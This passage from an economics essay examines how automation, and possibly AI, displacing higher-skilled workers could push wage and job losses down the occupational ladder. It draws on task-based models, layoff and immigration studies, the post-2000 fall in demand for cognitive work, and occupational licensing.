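where I is the identity matrix. The entry of J in row g and column j is the percentage change in group g's task share when group j's wage rises by 1%. White's calculation for vacancies has the same form, because it also adds up repeated rounds, though here the thing that passes from group to group is a loss of tasks instead of an opening.

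In an invented example, three groups (managers, clerks and cleaners) earn the same total amount. If clerks' pay falls by 1%, they take enough of the managers' tasks to lower managers' pay by 0.5%, and a 1% fall in managers' pay lowers clerks' pay by 0.5% in the same way. Between clerks and cleaners, the effect is 0.1% in either direction, and managers and cleaners never compete. The example assumes that λ is 1 and that automation lowers one group's wage by 10% before any reassignment.

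| Group whose tasks machines take | Managers' wage | Clerks' wage | Cleaners' wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −7.4% | −2.3% | −0.2% |
| Clerks | −2.3% | −7.0% | −0.6% |
| Cleaners | −0.2% | −0.6% | −9.1% |

When machines take managers' tasks, cleaners' wages fall by 0.2%, even though no manager does any cleaning. Managers take tasks from clerks, and clerks then take tasks from cleaners. The wage loss passes down the whole chain, weakening at each step.

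The example also shows that competition works in both directions, with managers losing as much from the automation of clerks' work as clerks lose from the automation of managers' work. A group's loss depends on how similar its work is to the automated work, not on its rank. When managers' tasks are automated, clerks lose more than cleaners because their work is more like managers' work.

Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for all kinds of work. With Y for the percentage growth in output and D for the percentage of its tasks that a group loses to machines, the change in group g's wage is

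(1/λ) × the sum over all groups j of θ × (Y − D)

where θ is the entry for g and j, and D is group j's loss. The full version adds a term for shifts between industries, which turns out to be small. A group whose own tasks are safe can still lose pay if it competes closely with groups whose tasks are not.

Restrepo's lecture slides, *Tasks, Automation, and Wage Inequality*, describe two extreme cases. If no group can do another's tasks, Θ has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, and each group bears its whole loss. If all groups are equally suited to every task, every row of Θ is the same, and automation raises everyone's wage by the same percentage. Real economies lie somewhere between these cases.

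### Estimating who competes with whom

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. A matrix for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate from 500 wage changes. They therefore assumed that more similar groups compete more strongly, and measured similarity by occupation, by industry, and by education and age.

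The occupational distance between two groups is half the sum of the absolute differences between their employment shares in each of 330 occupations. If 60% of one group are clerks and 40% are salespeople, while another group has 20% clerks and 80% salespeople, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It would be 0 if both groups had the same mix of jobs and 1 if they had no occupation in common. Industry distance uses the same calculation over 192 industries.

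A distance d becomes a similarity score through the function

f(d) = 1 / (1 + (1/d − 1)⁻²)

which gives 0.69 at a distance of 0.4 but only 0.06 at a distance of 0.8. Competition therefore fades quickly as groups become less alike. Each score also counts in proportion to the other group's share of national income, since a large group that loses its tasks puts more pressure on everyone else than a small one does.

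Acemoglu and Restrepo then used data to estimate how much weight each kind of similarity deserves. They first estimated how many tasks each group lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. To do this, they calculated how far robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery had reduced workers' share of each industry's income, and assigned those losses to the people who did routine jobs there. They then estimated how much a group's pay fell when similar groups lost tasks, allowing for the group's own losses.

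A group's pay fell by about 0.9% for each 1% of its own tasks that it lost, less than half of the 2% it would have lost without competition. If every other group also lost 1% of its tasks, the group's pay fell by about another 0.43% because of groups in similar occupations, 0.35% because of groups in similar industries, and 0.17% because of groups with similar education and age. Together, these ripple effects are about as large as the effect of the group's own losses.

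The method assumes that a group's loss of tasks is unrelated to anything else that changed its pay, which is a strong assumption over 36 years. Groups with similar jobs may also have lost union protection together, and the method could then attribute the resulting wage losses to competition between them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the direct effect of lost tasks held up after they controlled for falling union membership and Chinese imports. In his slides, Restrepo describes the estimated matrix as only a first step and lists how quickly firms reassign tasks among the open questions.

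### Who gained and who lost, 1980–2016

The table shows how competition between groups changes the estimated effects of automation. Both columns include the gain from higher output.

| Effect of automation, 1980–2016 | Without competition between groups | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of white male high-school graduates aged 26–35 | −13.3% | −5.5% |
| Wage of Hispanic women aged 36–45 without a high-school diploma | +2.6% | −3.3% |
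| Wage of all men without a diploma | −15.1% | −8.4% |
| Wage of all women without a diploma | −2.8% | −3.4% |
| Rise in the pay advantage of college graduates | 37.7% | 21.0% |
| Share of the change in the wage structure explained | 93% | 47% |

By competing for other workers' tasks, the young white men avoided more than half of the wage loss that automation would otherwise have caused them. Machines took few tasks from the Hispanic women, so automation alone would have raised their wages, but their wages fell because workers who had lost tasks competed for the women's tasks. Automation alone would also have narrowed the pay gap between men and women by about 6%, but displaced men took tasks that women had been doing, so the gap narrowed by only 2%.

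In the model, this reassignment doesn't change total output or average pay, so whatever displaced workers recover, other workers lose. Competition spreads the losses more evenly, so the share of the widening wage gaps between groups that automation explains falls from 93% to 47%. Their earlier comparison of groups, which left out ripple effects, attributed 50–70% of the widening to automation because it counted some of the spreading as part of the direct effect.

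A white male graduate who moves from a factory to a warehouse stays in the same group, so the matrix does not record his move. It captures the effect on pay from both layoffs and firms that stopped hiring, which suits a claim about wages, but it cannot separate the two.

### What happens if automation starts at the top

The groups that lost the most tasks from 1980 to 2016 were mainly people without a college degree, whereas the claim about AI starts with job losses among professionals. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) updates the estimates and uses them to simulate both cases.

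Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the first round of competition, J, and calculated Θ from it. Groups compete within 96 job categories, each a combination of industry and broad occupation. The estimates allow competition to be stronger between groups with similar jobs, or between groups whose education and age alone would predict similar pay. When they included all these channels together, only similarity in education and age mattered. This conflicts with the 2022 estimates, in which similar occupations mattered most. It is therefore fairly clear that wage losses spread to other workers, but much less clear which workers are affected.

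The extent to which losses spread hardly changed. A group of workers bears about 45% of a direct loss and passes the rest on to other groups. Automation reduced high-school graduates' pay by 4.3%, compared with 10.1% without competition between groups, and reduced the pay of people without a diploma by 8.1%, compared with 16.2%.

In the simulation, automation takes over only college graduates' tasks, enough to raise the economy's productivity by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, so the automated tasks are worth about 3.3% of national income. Their formulas imply that the growth in output alone would raise every group's wage by about 11%, ignoring shifts between industries. The difference between this figure and a group's simulated wage change is approximately how much competition from the displaced graduates lowers that group's wage.

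| Group | Wage change | Points lost to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | +3.1% | 8 |
| College graduates | −27.7% | – |
| Some college | +5.7% | 5 |
| High-school graduates | +6.9% | 4 |
| No high-school diploma | +8.0% | 3 |

Displaced graduates leave the pay of people without a diploma only about 3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The graduates' own pay ends up 39 points lower than growth alone would have made it. Postgraduates lose the most to competition, although they rank above the displaced graduates.

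All the other groups still end up better off, which contradicts the strong claim that job losses at the top leave people at the bottom with lower pay than before. But this result depends heavily on the model, in which everyone who wants work finds it and average pay must rise by 1.5% when productivity rises by 1%. So if college graduates lose more than a quarter of their pay, the other groups together have to gain. Had output not grown, competition alone would have cut the pay of people without a diploma by about 3%. That estimate is a better guide to the first years after a wave of layoffs, when savings from automation may not yet have led to more hiring.

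The equation for a single occupational level has the same structure. Growth in output raises demand for labour, d, and displaced graduates raise its supply, s. In the simulation, d exceeds s for every group except the one whose tasks machines took over.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that this kind of equation fits the past poorly. When a group loses 1% of the demand for its labour, its wage should fall by 1/(η + ε) percent. They take 0.5 as the lowest plausible value of η and 0.5 as a realistic value of ε, so wages should fall by at most 1% and hours worked by at most 0.5%. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016, each 1% loss of demand actually reduced wages by around 1.25% and hours by around 1.4%. They suspect this is because labour markets are not fully competitive. Some people earn more than their next-best job would pay, and when automation removes that premium, they lose both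 pay and work that they would gladly have kept. If so, the simulation probably understates how much work people lose.

### Layoffs at large German firms

The estimates of competition in the propagation matrix come from wages that moved together over several decades. Studies of sudden events can compare affected places or people with unaffected ones.

In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017) examined 62 mass layoffs in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. Each involved at least 500 people at a plant whose customers were mostly elsewhere. The plants had 8,123 employees on average and paid 27% more than the average plant in their district. A typical layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of employment in the district. Gathmann and colleagues paired each district with one that had a similar mix of industries, ages and skills but no such layoff.

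After the layoff, wages in the district showed no lasting fall compared with the paired district, and other firms cut jobs too. Under the wage equation alone, laid-off workers would have pushed wages down and other firms nearby would have hired more people. Four years later, these firms employed 1.4% fewer people, and total employment in the district was 3.7% lower, almost twice the original loss. The cuts at other firms began a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff caused them. They were largest, at about 5%, in the same broad industry, probably because firms benefit from having similar firms nearby.

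Gathmann and colleagues give two possible reasons why wages held up. Collective agreements may have prevented German employers from cutting pay (the last row of the first table). Or workers may have been very willing to leave, which makes ε large and w small. There is good evidence that many left. People under 50 who had worked anywhere in the district were about as likely to have a job four years later as people in the paired districts, because many found work in other districts. People over 50 seldom moved, and the share with a job fell by 3.4 percentage points.

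Many laid-off workers also never competed for other jobs. Four years later, they were almost 40 percentage points less likely to be employed than workers in the paired districts, and a third had left employment covered by German social security, many of them for early retirement. Those who found jobs earned about 8% less than before.

Like displacement by automation, these layoffs permanently removed well-paid jobs, but the losses were local. If AI removed the same jobs everywhere, moving to another district would help much less, and wages might have to fall further. The study reports average wages among full-time workers in each district, so wages could still have fallen among the lowest paid. Smaller layoffs may not affect nearby firms in this way, since Gathmann and colleagues note that two studies of smaller job losses, at smaller firms, found no spillovers.

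### When newcomers do the same work

The end of the Soviet Union provided an unusually clean test of competition within one highly skilled occupation. Many Soviet mathematicians, who were strong in some fields but not others, emigrated after 1992. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet research to those whose research did not.

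After the Soviets arrived, the Americans in overlapping fields published less. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or to stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' work made up for the Americans' lost output, but total output did not grow much.

The likely reason is that university posts and pages in leading journals did not increase with the number of mathematicians, so demand hardly grew and d was close to zero. Universities do not usually cut professors' salaries when they have too many applicants, so the harm took the form of worse jobs and shorter careers. It also depended closely on similarity, since a mathematician in one field could suffer while a colleague in the same department who worked in another field did not.

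The Soviet mathematicians had not lost their jobs to machines, and most of them competed for jobs at their own level, so the study is better evidence about the first step down the job ladder than about the last. It shows that qualified arrivals can push established professionals into worse positions when the number of positions is fixed. Mathematicians who moved to lower-ranked universities may have taken posts that others would have had, but the study does not follow those others. The effect would probably be smaller in care homes and warehouses, which can add posts more easily than mathematics departments can.

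### Overqualified immigrants in Britain

A cascade brings educated people into low-paid work, as immigration to Britain has. According to Innovations Report's *The impact of immigration on UK wages*, immigrants had more education on average than British-born workers, but recent arrivals worked in less skilled and lower-paid jobs than British-born people with similar schooling. They were overrepresented among the lowest-paid quarter of workers.

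Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) estimated that immigration lowered pay for the lowest-paid fifth of British-born workers and slightly raised it for those in the upper part of the pay range. The losses occurred at the pay levels where immigrants worked, rather than the levels their education would predict. On average, British-born workers gained slightly.

Other immigration studies usually group immigrants by education or experience and look for effects on natives with the same qualifications. If an immigrant engineer works in a kitchen, researchers using this method would look for wage effects among engineers and miss those among cooks. Frattini and colleagues avoided this problem by not assuming which natives an immigrant competes with. Research on displaced professionals would have to do the same, because a former accountant working at a front desk competes with receptionists.

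*Inequality and immigration*, a later article, calls this harm to wages small. Researchers also disagree about the wage effects of immigration more generally. In *The Impact of Immigration*, Dustmann contrasts Card, who found only a minor effect on American wages, with Borjas, who found harm, and Ottaviano and Peri, who found gains.

The British evidence is still the closest of the three to the lower end of a cascade. Its main weakness is that immigrants add customers as well as workers, so immigration raises both d and s. A displaced professional was already a customer and now has less to spend, though cheaper goods may partly offset this.

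Immigrants who start in low-paid jobs may also move up as they learn the language and employers come to recognize their qualifications. Huckfeldt found no sign that Americans who had moved to lower-paid occupations after a layoff moved back up within two or three years. If the higher-paid jobs have disappeared permanently, these workers may compete for lower-paid work much longer than an immigrant engineer does.

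## The fall in demand for skilled work after 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for highly skilled work in the United States fell after 2000. They argue that graduates then moved into jobs that people without degrees used to do, and that those people moved into lower jobs or stopped working. In their words, having a degree became "more about beating out less educated workers for the Barista or clerical job". Studies of layoffs, immigration and hiring each cover one part of this sequence.

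They sort occupations into three groups. Managers, professionals and technical workers do cognitive work. Office, sales and production workers do routine work, meaning tasks with rules that a computer or robot can follow. Labourers, drivers and service workers such as cleaners do manual work. Average pay falls in that order, so the groups form an occupational ladder.

### Building a system and then maintaining it

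In the usual economic models, a firm gets the benefit of professional work as the work is done. Beaudry and colleagues assume instead that cognitive work builds up a stock, which they call organizational capital. It includes the systems and procedures that allow a firm to make use of computers. The stock Ω changes over time according to

dΩ/dt = L − δΩ

where L is the amount of cognitive work the firm employs and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

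Suppose a firm has a stock of 100, of which 10% wears out each year, so it needs 10 units of cognitive work a year to maintain it. A new technology then makes a stock of 150 worthwhile. If the firm builds up to that level evenly over five years, it needs 20 units of work in the first year and 24 in the fifth, but only 15 a year once the stock is complete. Its demand for cognitive work falls by more than a third from its peak, although the technology works as well as ever. Gyetvay (2015), in *Did Canada Experience a Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks?*, gives the example of a grocery store that hires a technician to automate its inventory records. The store needs the technician full-time during the installation and only for occasional repairs afterwards.

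Organizational capital also replaces routine workers, such as the clerk who used to count the grocery store's stock, so demand for routine work falls both while firms are building this capital and afterwards.

Beaudry and colleagues place the turning point around 2000, when the boom in technology shares ended. They acknowledge that a model with separate causes for the rise and fall in demand might fit the data equally well. The cascade depends on demand falling at the top, whatever the reason.

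### How the loss reaches people without degrees

In the model, people choose whichever work pays them most. They can also stay at home and produce something worth A. Some people at home are always willing to work for A, so routine work pays non-graduates A. Graduates are slightly better at routine work, so it pays them (1 + α)A.

Each graduate has a rank ψ between 0 (best at cognitive work) and 1 (worst), and earns w/√ψ in a cognitive job, where w is the price of a unit of cognitive work. Setting that equal to (1 + α)A gives the share of graduates who do cognitive work:

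(w / ((1 + α)A))²

Non-graduates produce a fraction b of the cognitive work that graduates of the same rank do, so a share (bw/A)² of them work in cognitive jobs. This share and the graduates' share are both proportional to the square of w, the price of cognitive work, so a 5% fall in that price reduces the number of people doing cognitive work by about 10%.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 graduates and 2,000 non-graduates, in which A is $100 a day and α is 0.2. The example keeps the amount of routine work that firms want fixed at 1,800 units to isolate the effect of the graduates' moves.

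| | At the peak | After the fall | Average daily pay, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in cognitive jobs | 800 | 720 | $240 |
| Graduates in routine jobs | 200 | 280 | $120 |
| Non-graduates in cognitive jobs | 200 | 180 | $200 |
| Non-graduates in routine jobs | 1,560 | 1,464 | $100 |
| Non-graduates without paid work | 240 | 356 | – |

In this model, when 100 cognitive jobs disappear, most of them held by graduates, every graduate still has work but 116 more non-graduates are out of work. The number is above 100 because each graduate who moves into routine work does as much of it as 1.2 non-graduates. Non-graduates lose out because firms want only a limited amount of routine work at the going wage, not because employers rank applicants.

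Average wages barely reflect these changes. Pay per unit of cognitive work has fallen, but the least productive people have left cognitive jobs, and under the model's formulas the two effects on average pay in those jobs cancel exactly. The average for all working non-graduates falls by only 0.4%, from $111.40 to $110.90.

The formal model cannot produce lower wages in routine work, where displaced graduates go, because the value of staying at home fixes the routine wage. A non-graduate who leaves a routine job in the model loses nothing, since staying at home is worth just as much. To predict wages, Beaudry and colleagues use a looser supply-and-demand argument that includes manual work. In this argument, cognitive pay falls because demand for cognitive work falls. Routine pay falls because demand for routine work drops while graduates move into it. Workers from higher occupations also move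 into manual jobs, so manual employment grows, manual pay falls, and some of the least skilled people stop working.

### What the surveys measured

Beaudry and colleagues tested their account on data from a monthly US household survey, covering about 1980 to 2011. The table separates the survey data from the conclusions they drew.

| Step | Recorded in the survey | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls at the top | The share of working-age people in cognitive jobs rose until 2000, then levelled off | Demand fell, since the population kept getting more educated |
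| Graduates move down | Graduates shifted towards routine and manual occupations after 2000 | They moved because cognitive demand had fallen |
| Non-graduates move further down | High-school graduates left routine work for manual work, and their employment rate fell relative to college graduates' | College graduates pushed them out |
| Manual pay falls | Average real pay in manual jobs rose by almost 6% from 2000 to 2010 | Pay for a given level of skill fell by about 8% |

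The second step has the firmest support. Beaudry and colleagues scored each occupation for its use of mathematics and its responsibility for planning, then averaged the scores over the jobs that graduates held. This average rose until about 2000 and then fell, while the manual content of graduates' jobs was higher in the 2000s than at any time since 1980. The changes in cognitive content were small, though, with the average staying between 1% below its 1990 level and 3% above it.

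Each occupation's scores are fixed, so the average changes only when people move between occupations. Hershbein and Kahn's data on job advertisements suggest that many sales jobs came to involve data analysis after 2007, but a graduate who took one would still count as having moved to less skilled work. The survey also adopted new occupation codes in 2003, and the share of graduates in routine jobs jumped that year. Beaudry and colleagues concede that the new codes may explain the jump, but they find the same trend in the later years alone.

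The change was sharpest for people starting their careers. *The Declining Fortunes of the Young since 2000* (2014), a later paper by the same economists, follows successive groups of graduates from the year they entered the job market. According to a passage quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2014), the share starting in cognitive jobs rose by about ten percentage points between the 1994 and 1998 entrants. It then fell for nearly every group after 2000, and the 2010 entrants were back at about the 1990 level. One could therefore also describe the change as a return to normal after an unusual boom, which is close to what the model implies.

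### How many people moved down

Valletta (2018) reports in *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* that, among workers whose highest qualification was a four-year degree, the share in non-routine cognitive jobs fell from about 68% in 2000 to 64% in 2015. Among those with postgraduate degrees, it stayed at about 90%.

Workers with only a four-year degree made up 20.5% of the workforce aged 25 to 64 in 2000 and 24.7% in 2015. Those outside cognitive jobs therefore grew from about 6.6% of the workforce to 8.9%, an increase of 2.3 points. About 1.3 points of this would have occurred even if the share of these graduates in cognitive jobs had stayed at 68%, because there were more graduates. Many of the extra graduates would probably have done the same jobs without a degree, so they add little to competition for those jobs. The remaining point, about one worker in a hundred over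 15 years, is a better estimate of how many moved down from cognitive jobs.

Beaudry and colleagues calculate a much larger effect. They assume that cognitive employment would otherwise have kept growing at its pre-2000 rate, and that each missing cognitive job put one person out of work. Without that shortfall, the employment rate would have been about 5% higher. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that the comparison is very meaningful. The 5% figure includes all the jobs that never appeared, while the estimate of one in a hundred counts only the worsening of graduates' chances since 2000. The pre-2000 trend is also an odd baseline, because their theory treats the 1990s as a temporary building boom.

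### Did pay in manual jobs fall?

The cascade implies lower pay in the lowest group of occupations, but the evidence for this step depends most on assumptions. Average pay rose in all three groups of occupations between 2000 and 2010. When Beaudry and colleagues held workers' age, sex and education constant, the rise shrank to about 2% in cognitive jobs and 1% in manual ones.

They suspected that workers had also become more skilled in ways the survey does not record. To allow for this, they ranked all young high-school graduates by wage, counting those without a job as earning zero, and tracked the wage at a fixed position in the ranking. They treated the average wage between the 37th and 40th percentiles as the price of manual work, because most employed people in that range had manual jobs. For the price of cognitive work, they used the wages of young college graduates between the 80th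 and 90th percentiles. After 2000, the price of cognitive work fell by about 2% and the price of manual work by about 8%.

This method assumes that a person's place in the ranking reflects skill, so people who stop working are those who would have earned least. Suppose 30 of 100 people have no job. The person in 38th place is the eighth-lowest-paid worker. If five better-paid workers lose their jobs, 35 people count as earning zero, and the person in 38th place is now the third-lowest-paid worker. The recorded price falls although nobody still working has had a change in pay. Since many builders and factory workers lost good jobs in those years, some of the 8% may have arisen this way. Beaudry and colleagues call their assumptions strong and the prices crude approximations.

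The estimated falls in pay also conflict with the theory. People would move down by choice only if pay fell more at the top than at the bottom, but the estimates show a larger fall at the bottom. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that unions may have held up pay in routine jobs, so that people who could not get those jobs had to take manual work even though it paid less.

The wage equation for a single rung gives a rough check. Manual jobs are about 15% of all jobs in Valletta's data. If every graduate who moved down pushed one other person into manual work, the number of manual workers would rise by almost 7%. With no growth in demand and both elasticities at 0.5, their pay would fall by the same percentage, close to the 8% estimate. But if the pressure had spread evenly over all workers without a four-year degree, who were 61% of the workforce, their pay would have fallen by less than 2%.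 The graduates' moves can explain the 8% only if nearly all the pressure reached the bottom and almost nobody left work, but in Beaudry and colleagues' account, many people did leave.

### Recessions and the Canadian comparison

The 2000s began with a recession and ended with a much deeper one. Recessions temporarily push people into lower occupations, so they might explain the pattern without a lasting change in demand. Beaudry and colleagues answer that the changes from 2000 to 2007 look much like those from 2000 to 2010, so the financial crisis cannot have caused them. In the published version (2016), they add that jobs created by the housing bubble had hidden the effects until the bubble burst.

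In a master's essay, Gyetvay repeated their analysis for Canada from 1990 to 2012. The share of new Canadian graduates who entered cognitive jobs also fell sharply around 2000. Workers who lost highly skilled jobs after that stayed out of work longer and more often took less skilled ones. But demand for skilled work recovered after about 2005, and by the end of the period new graduates were as likely to enter cognitive jobs as in the mid-1990s.

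Canadian firms adopted much the same computer systems, so if completing those systems had caused a lasting fall in demand for skilled workers, Canada should have seen one too. The Canadian evidence suggests that a slump in this demand can push people into lower occupations, but it weakens the explanation based on organizational capital.

### Were graduates the ones pushing?

Factories were closing in the same years, partly because of imports, and software was replacing clerks. In *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, the economist David Autor attributes falling real pay among workers without college degrees to the loss of specialized middle-skill jobs, which moved these workers into low-paid jobs that need only general skills. On this view, the extra competition for those jobs came from former machinists and clerks, and it could have happened without any graduates moving into lower occupations.

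Beaudry and colleagues' own data offer some support for the view that the loss of routine jobs, rather than competition from college graduates, pushed high-school graduates into low-paid work. High-school graduates were already leaving middle-paid occupations for low-paid ones in the 1990s, when college graduates were still moving up. Beaudry and colleagues reply that this movement grew stronger after 2000, and that pay in low-paid jobs had been rising in the 1990s, which suggests that demand was then growing faster than the number of workers arriving. But routine employment also began to fall much faster around 2000, so the timing fits both explanations. Separating them would take records that follow individual workers, or a comparison between places where college graduates moved down and places where only factories closed, because a national survey cannot distinguish the two.

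### More graduates, and different ones

Graduates could also have moved down because there were too many of them. The Cleveland Fed (2025), a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that the college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates out-earn others, peaked at over 100% around 2000 and later fell to 90%. The relative supply of graduates grew particularly fast over the same period. On this account, demand for graduates plausibly kept growing and prevented a larger fall in the premium.

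Beaudry and colleagues answer that cognitive employment stopped growing even though the supply of educated workers rose as fast as before. With steady demand, the extra graduates should have lowered the price of cognitive work and increased the number of people doing it. This reply depends on their adjustment for education, which assumes that each additional graduate is as likely to suit a cognitive job as existing graduates of the same age and sex.

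The fall in graduates' chance of having a cognitive job may reflect a change in who earns degrees rather than a fall in demand. Valletta points out that enrolment at for-profit colleges expanded rapidly after 2000 and that their students seem to have gained little in pay. The chance could have fallen from 68% in 2000 to 64% in 2015 even if it stayed at 68% for the kind of person who already earned degrees in 2000. The additional graduates would need to have had a 44% chance, which does not seem far-fetched. Beaudry and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at young workers of all education levels together. These workers' real wages fell at every level of the pay scale after 2000, most of all at the bottom. This shows that young people's pay did fall, but not that graduates caused the fall.

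Valletta also tried to distinguish the cascade from job polarization, which does not require demand to fall at the top. He reasoned that if graduates were competing harder with others for similar work, their pay advantage within each broad group of occupations should shrink. But for people with only a four-year degree, it grew from about 32% over high-school graduates in 2000 to 38% in 2015. Their overall advantage stalled because more of them worked in routine jobs, a shift both theories predict. Only postgraduates lost some of their advantage within occupational groups, about two percentage points between 2010 and 2015. Valletta concluded that both processes played a part.

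### Whether the pattern lasted

Later research gives clearer evidence that growth in demand for graduates slowed than that demand began to fall in 2000. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) used data up to 2023 to separate the effects of supply and demand. They estimate that demand raised the premium for decades, by less and less after the mid-1980s, and began to lower it around 2010. The estimated decline is uncertain because their model also has the growing supply of graduates raising the premium after about 2005, when more graduates should lower it. They place little weight on that supply estimate, and if it is too high, the model also overstates how much demand lowered the premium.

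They also found that firms now switch more easily between graduates and other workers. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups rose from about 2.5 in 1961–1996 to about 6 in 1997–2023. A 10% increase in the relative number of graduates would have lowered their relative pay by about 4% in the earlier period and by less than 2% in the later one. Graduates who cannot find graduate work can now more easily do other people's jobs, which limits the fall in their own pay but increases competition for other workers.

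Highly paid employment has since grown while growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*. A continuing cascade would have produced the opposite pattern. The share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has grown by more than half since 2010. These totals do not show whether an individual graduate's chances of getting skilled work have recovered, since the number of graduates has grown too.

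Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) present a variant of the organizational-capital idea in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. They use text data to show that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and fewer of these workers as the technologies age. In their model, the rapid creation of new technologies from the 1970s raises the college premium by 32%, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s, after the pace of creation slows.

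The most recent estimate casts doubt on whether demand for graduates fell at all in the 2000s. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on AI and expertise, cites Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín's finding that the years since 2022 have seen the first sustained fall since 1914 in demand for college-educated workers relative to others. Beaudry and colleagues could still be right, because they measured demand for cognitive work, not relative demand for graduates. If demand for routine work fell just as fast after 2000, relative demand for graduates would have held steady while everyone's prospects got worse. But in that case, workers in the lowest occupations were under pressure from both groups above them, and graduates account for less of that pressure than the word "cascading" suggests.

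## What can stop the cascade

Average pay in manual jobs rose in the 2000s, even though Beaudry and colleagues think people were moving into those jobs from higher occupations. One possible reason is that employers also needed more manual workers. New arrivals lower pay only when they outnumber the extra workers employers want.

### When demand grows at the bottom

Between 1980 and 2005, computers took over much of the work of clerks and machine operators, and many people without degrees moved into services such as cleaning, catering and personal care. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, Autor and Dorn (2013) compared local labour markets across the United States. In places that had specialized in routine work, employers adopted more information technology and more low-skilled workers moved into services. Earnings in those places grew at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale,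 despite the larger inflow of workers into low-paid services.

Autor and Dorn attribute this to cheaper automation combined with consumers' taste for variety. Suppose 1,000 people work in a town, 500 making furniture and 500 in services such as haircuts and care. New machines double what each furniture maker produces, at negligible cost. If households want furniture and services in the same proportions as before, 333 people can make enough furniture and the other 667 work in services. Services gain 167 workers, and the town can consume a third more of everything. If households instead spent all the gains on furniture, services would gain no workers.

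The result depends on households spending their gains on services that still need people. Computers that followed fixed rules could do a clerk's work but could not clean a hotel room. If machines can also clean and drive, the extra spending will go to the machines' owners.

AI could also reduce spending on services by displacing professionals, who buy a lot of them. Suppose 100 professionals earning $150,000 each lose their jobs and end up in service work paying $35,000. Their combined income falls by $11.5 million a year. If they used to spend 15% of that on local services, and two-thirds of the price of a service goes to wages, the lost spending paid for about 33 service jobs, so service work would have 100 more workers and about 33 fewer jobs.

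Their former employers save $15 million in salaries. If the AI costs $3 million, the other $12 million goes to customers, through lower prices, or to shareholders. If customers and shareholders also spend 15% of it on services, that pays for 34 jobs, which replaces the jobs lost but adds none for the arrivals. If most of the money goes to wealthy investors who spend 5%, it pays for 11. Employing all the arrivals at the old wage would require spending nearly 60% of the $12 million on services, unless spending on other things created jobs for some of them elsewhere.

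Some of those other jobs may be in occupations that do not exist yet. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay about AI by Autor and Neil Thompson, reports that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new work pays more because few people have the skills for it. The article describes how wartime factory building helped move local workers into better-paid jobs. But Autor and Thompson note that new work usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost their value. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

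Deming and colleagues found that growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled. Displaced professionals could therefore face a weaker job market than the clerks did.

### Barriers that keep newcomers out

In the United States, a former accountant must complete a nursing programme and pass an exam to get a licence as a registered nurse. Licensing covered about 5% of American workers in the 1950s and about 29% six decades later.

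*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023) matched state licensing rules to survey records on 12,004 workers in 54 low- and middle-paid occupations to see who changed occupation over 15 months. It found that requiring a licence reduced the probability that a worker entered an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%. Another study, summarized by the Cato Institute, found that licensing reduces an occupation's labour supply by 17–27% on average.

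Licensing barriers probably do less to stop displaced professionals. Jackson attributes most of the effect to fees and to minimum ages and levels of schooling. A 45-year-old former accountant easily meets the minimums and may have savings for the fee, so the rules mainly exclude younger and less educated applicants. Jackson analysed only people who had a job at both the start and the end of the period. Kleiner and Xu (2025), in *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, found that licensing is less of a barrier to people without a job than to those changing jobs. A Cato Institute summary (2020) of their earlier work suggests that the unemployed may have more time to meet the requirements.

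Long training requirements are harder to get around. Suppose a displaced accountant could earn $40,000 a year at a hotel desk, or spend two years studying nursing and then earn $80,000. With $30,000 in fees, the course costs $110,000 including lost pay, and the extra earnings cover that in under three years. The course is a good investment at 45 but a poor one at 62. Even a 45-year-old can take it only if they can live for two years without wages. People without savings have to take jobs they can start at once, so displaced workers move into those jobs first.

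Physical work also puts some people off, especially older office workers who would have to carry roofing materials or lift patients. But Robinson found that displaced men who changed occupation moved, on average, to work that needed more strength.

If some occupations are hard to enter, the others should get more newcomers. Suppose 100 people would have spread evenly across ten occupations, but licensing closes four. Each of the remaining six then gets about 17 people instead of 10. *The Spillover Effects of Occupational Licensing* (Dodini 2024) tests for this effect by comparing similar workers on either side of state borders where licensing rules differed. Where licensing among workers with similar skills was ten percentage points higher, earnings were 1.6–2.3% lower across all occupations. The losses were larger for women, Black workers and foreign-born Hispanic workers.

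However, Dodini found no evidence that licensing had sent more workers into the open occupations, where employment also fell. The likelier explanation is that workers had fewer alternatives. If barbers need a licence, a restaurant can pay its waiters less without worrying that they will leave to cut hair. Licensing can therefore lower pay in open occupations before any displaced professionals arrive. Mass layoffs may still push more workers into these occupations, because a laid-off accountant has to find another job, while a waiter who cannot become a barber can keep waiting tables.

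### When automation changes the skill a job needs

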